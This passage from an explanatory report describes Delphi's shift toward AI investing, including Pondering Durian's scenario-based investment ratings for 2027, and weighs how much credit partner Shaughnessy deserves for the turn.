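In the essay, Pondering Durian rates each type of investment under four scenarios for 2027, which range from AI automating most of its own research (about 30% likely) to progress falling back to its old pace (about 10% likely). In his ratings, companies that check AI's work or keep AI agents secure do well in three scenarios and are neutral in the fourth. Shares in the leading AI labs do best in the first and very badly in the last. He also treats the fall in technology shares that autumn as a chance to buy.

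The directories list no sale or large gain from Delphi's AI holdings outside crypto, and they date too few of those deals to show whether Delphi was investing faster. By late 2026 Delphi had the staff and the plan that Macedo wanted, but no public results to show that what it had learned gave it an edge.

### Who drove the turn

In July 2025, two of Shaughnessy's partners credited him with being early to AI. Lulla said on Limitless that Shaughnessy "really was early to the AI trend", and Macedo told him on The Delphi Podcast that he had been "in it very early" and was "helping us all get up to speed". Lulla's remark is better evidence because Macedo was being polite to his host. Shaughnessy was not on Limitless, and Lulla brought him up unprompted while explaining why Delphi had become interested in AI.

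"Early" here means early for Delphi. The two years Lulla mentions go back to mid-2023, when ChatGPT had been out for more than six months and much of the technology industry was already pursuing AI. No AI work by Shaughnessy from that year has surfaced, so the claim depends on his partners' memories.

Other people built most of what came next. Macedo said that Shaughnessy had helped, but that *Situational Awareness* convinced him, and the accelerators followed. Shaughnessy credited the accelerators to "Jose, Luke, Kevin, and the team", and six reports on crypto AI to Pondering Durian. Pondering Durian also wrote *The Decade Ahead*, in which he thanks Macedo for the idea and does not mention Shaughnessy.

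Shaughnessy made a larger claim in October 2025, when he introduced himself as a founding partner of Delphi Ventures and said, "We are leading a lot of AI efforts at Delphi". By "we" he most likely meant the investment arm, which was making the AI investments. Haverty's role does not contradict this, because the directories that list him date from 2026. They show who handled AI deals by then, but are weak evidence of who first argued for them.

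Shaughnessy was an early advocate of AI within Delphi who helped persuade his partners and became the main host of its AI interviews. The available evidence does not show that he led Delphi's turn to AI, since Macedo started the accelerators and Pondering Durian ran the research.
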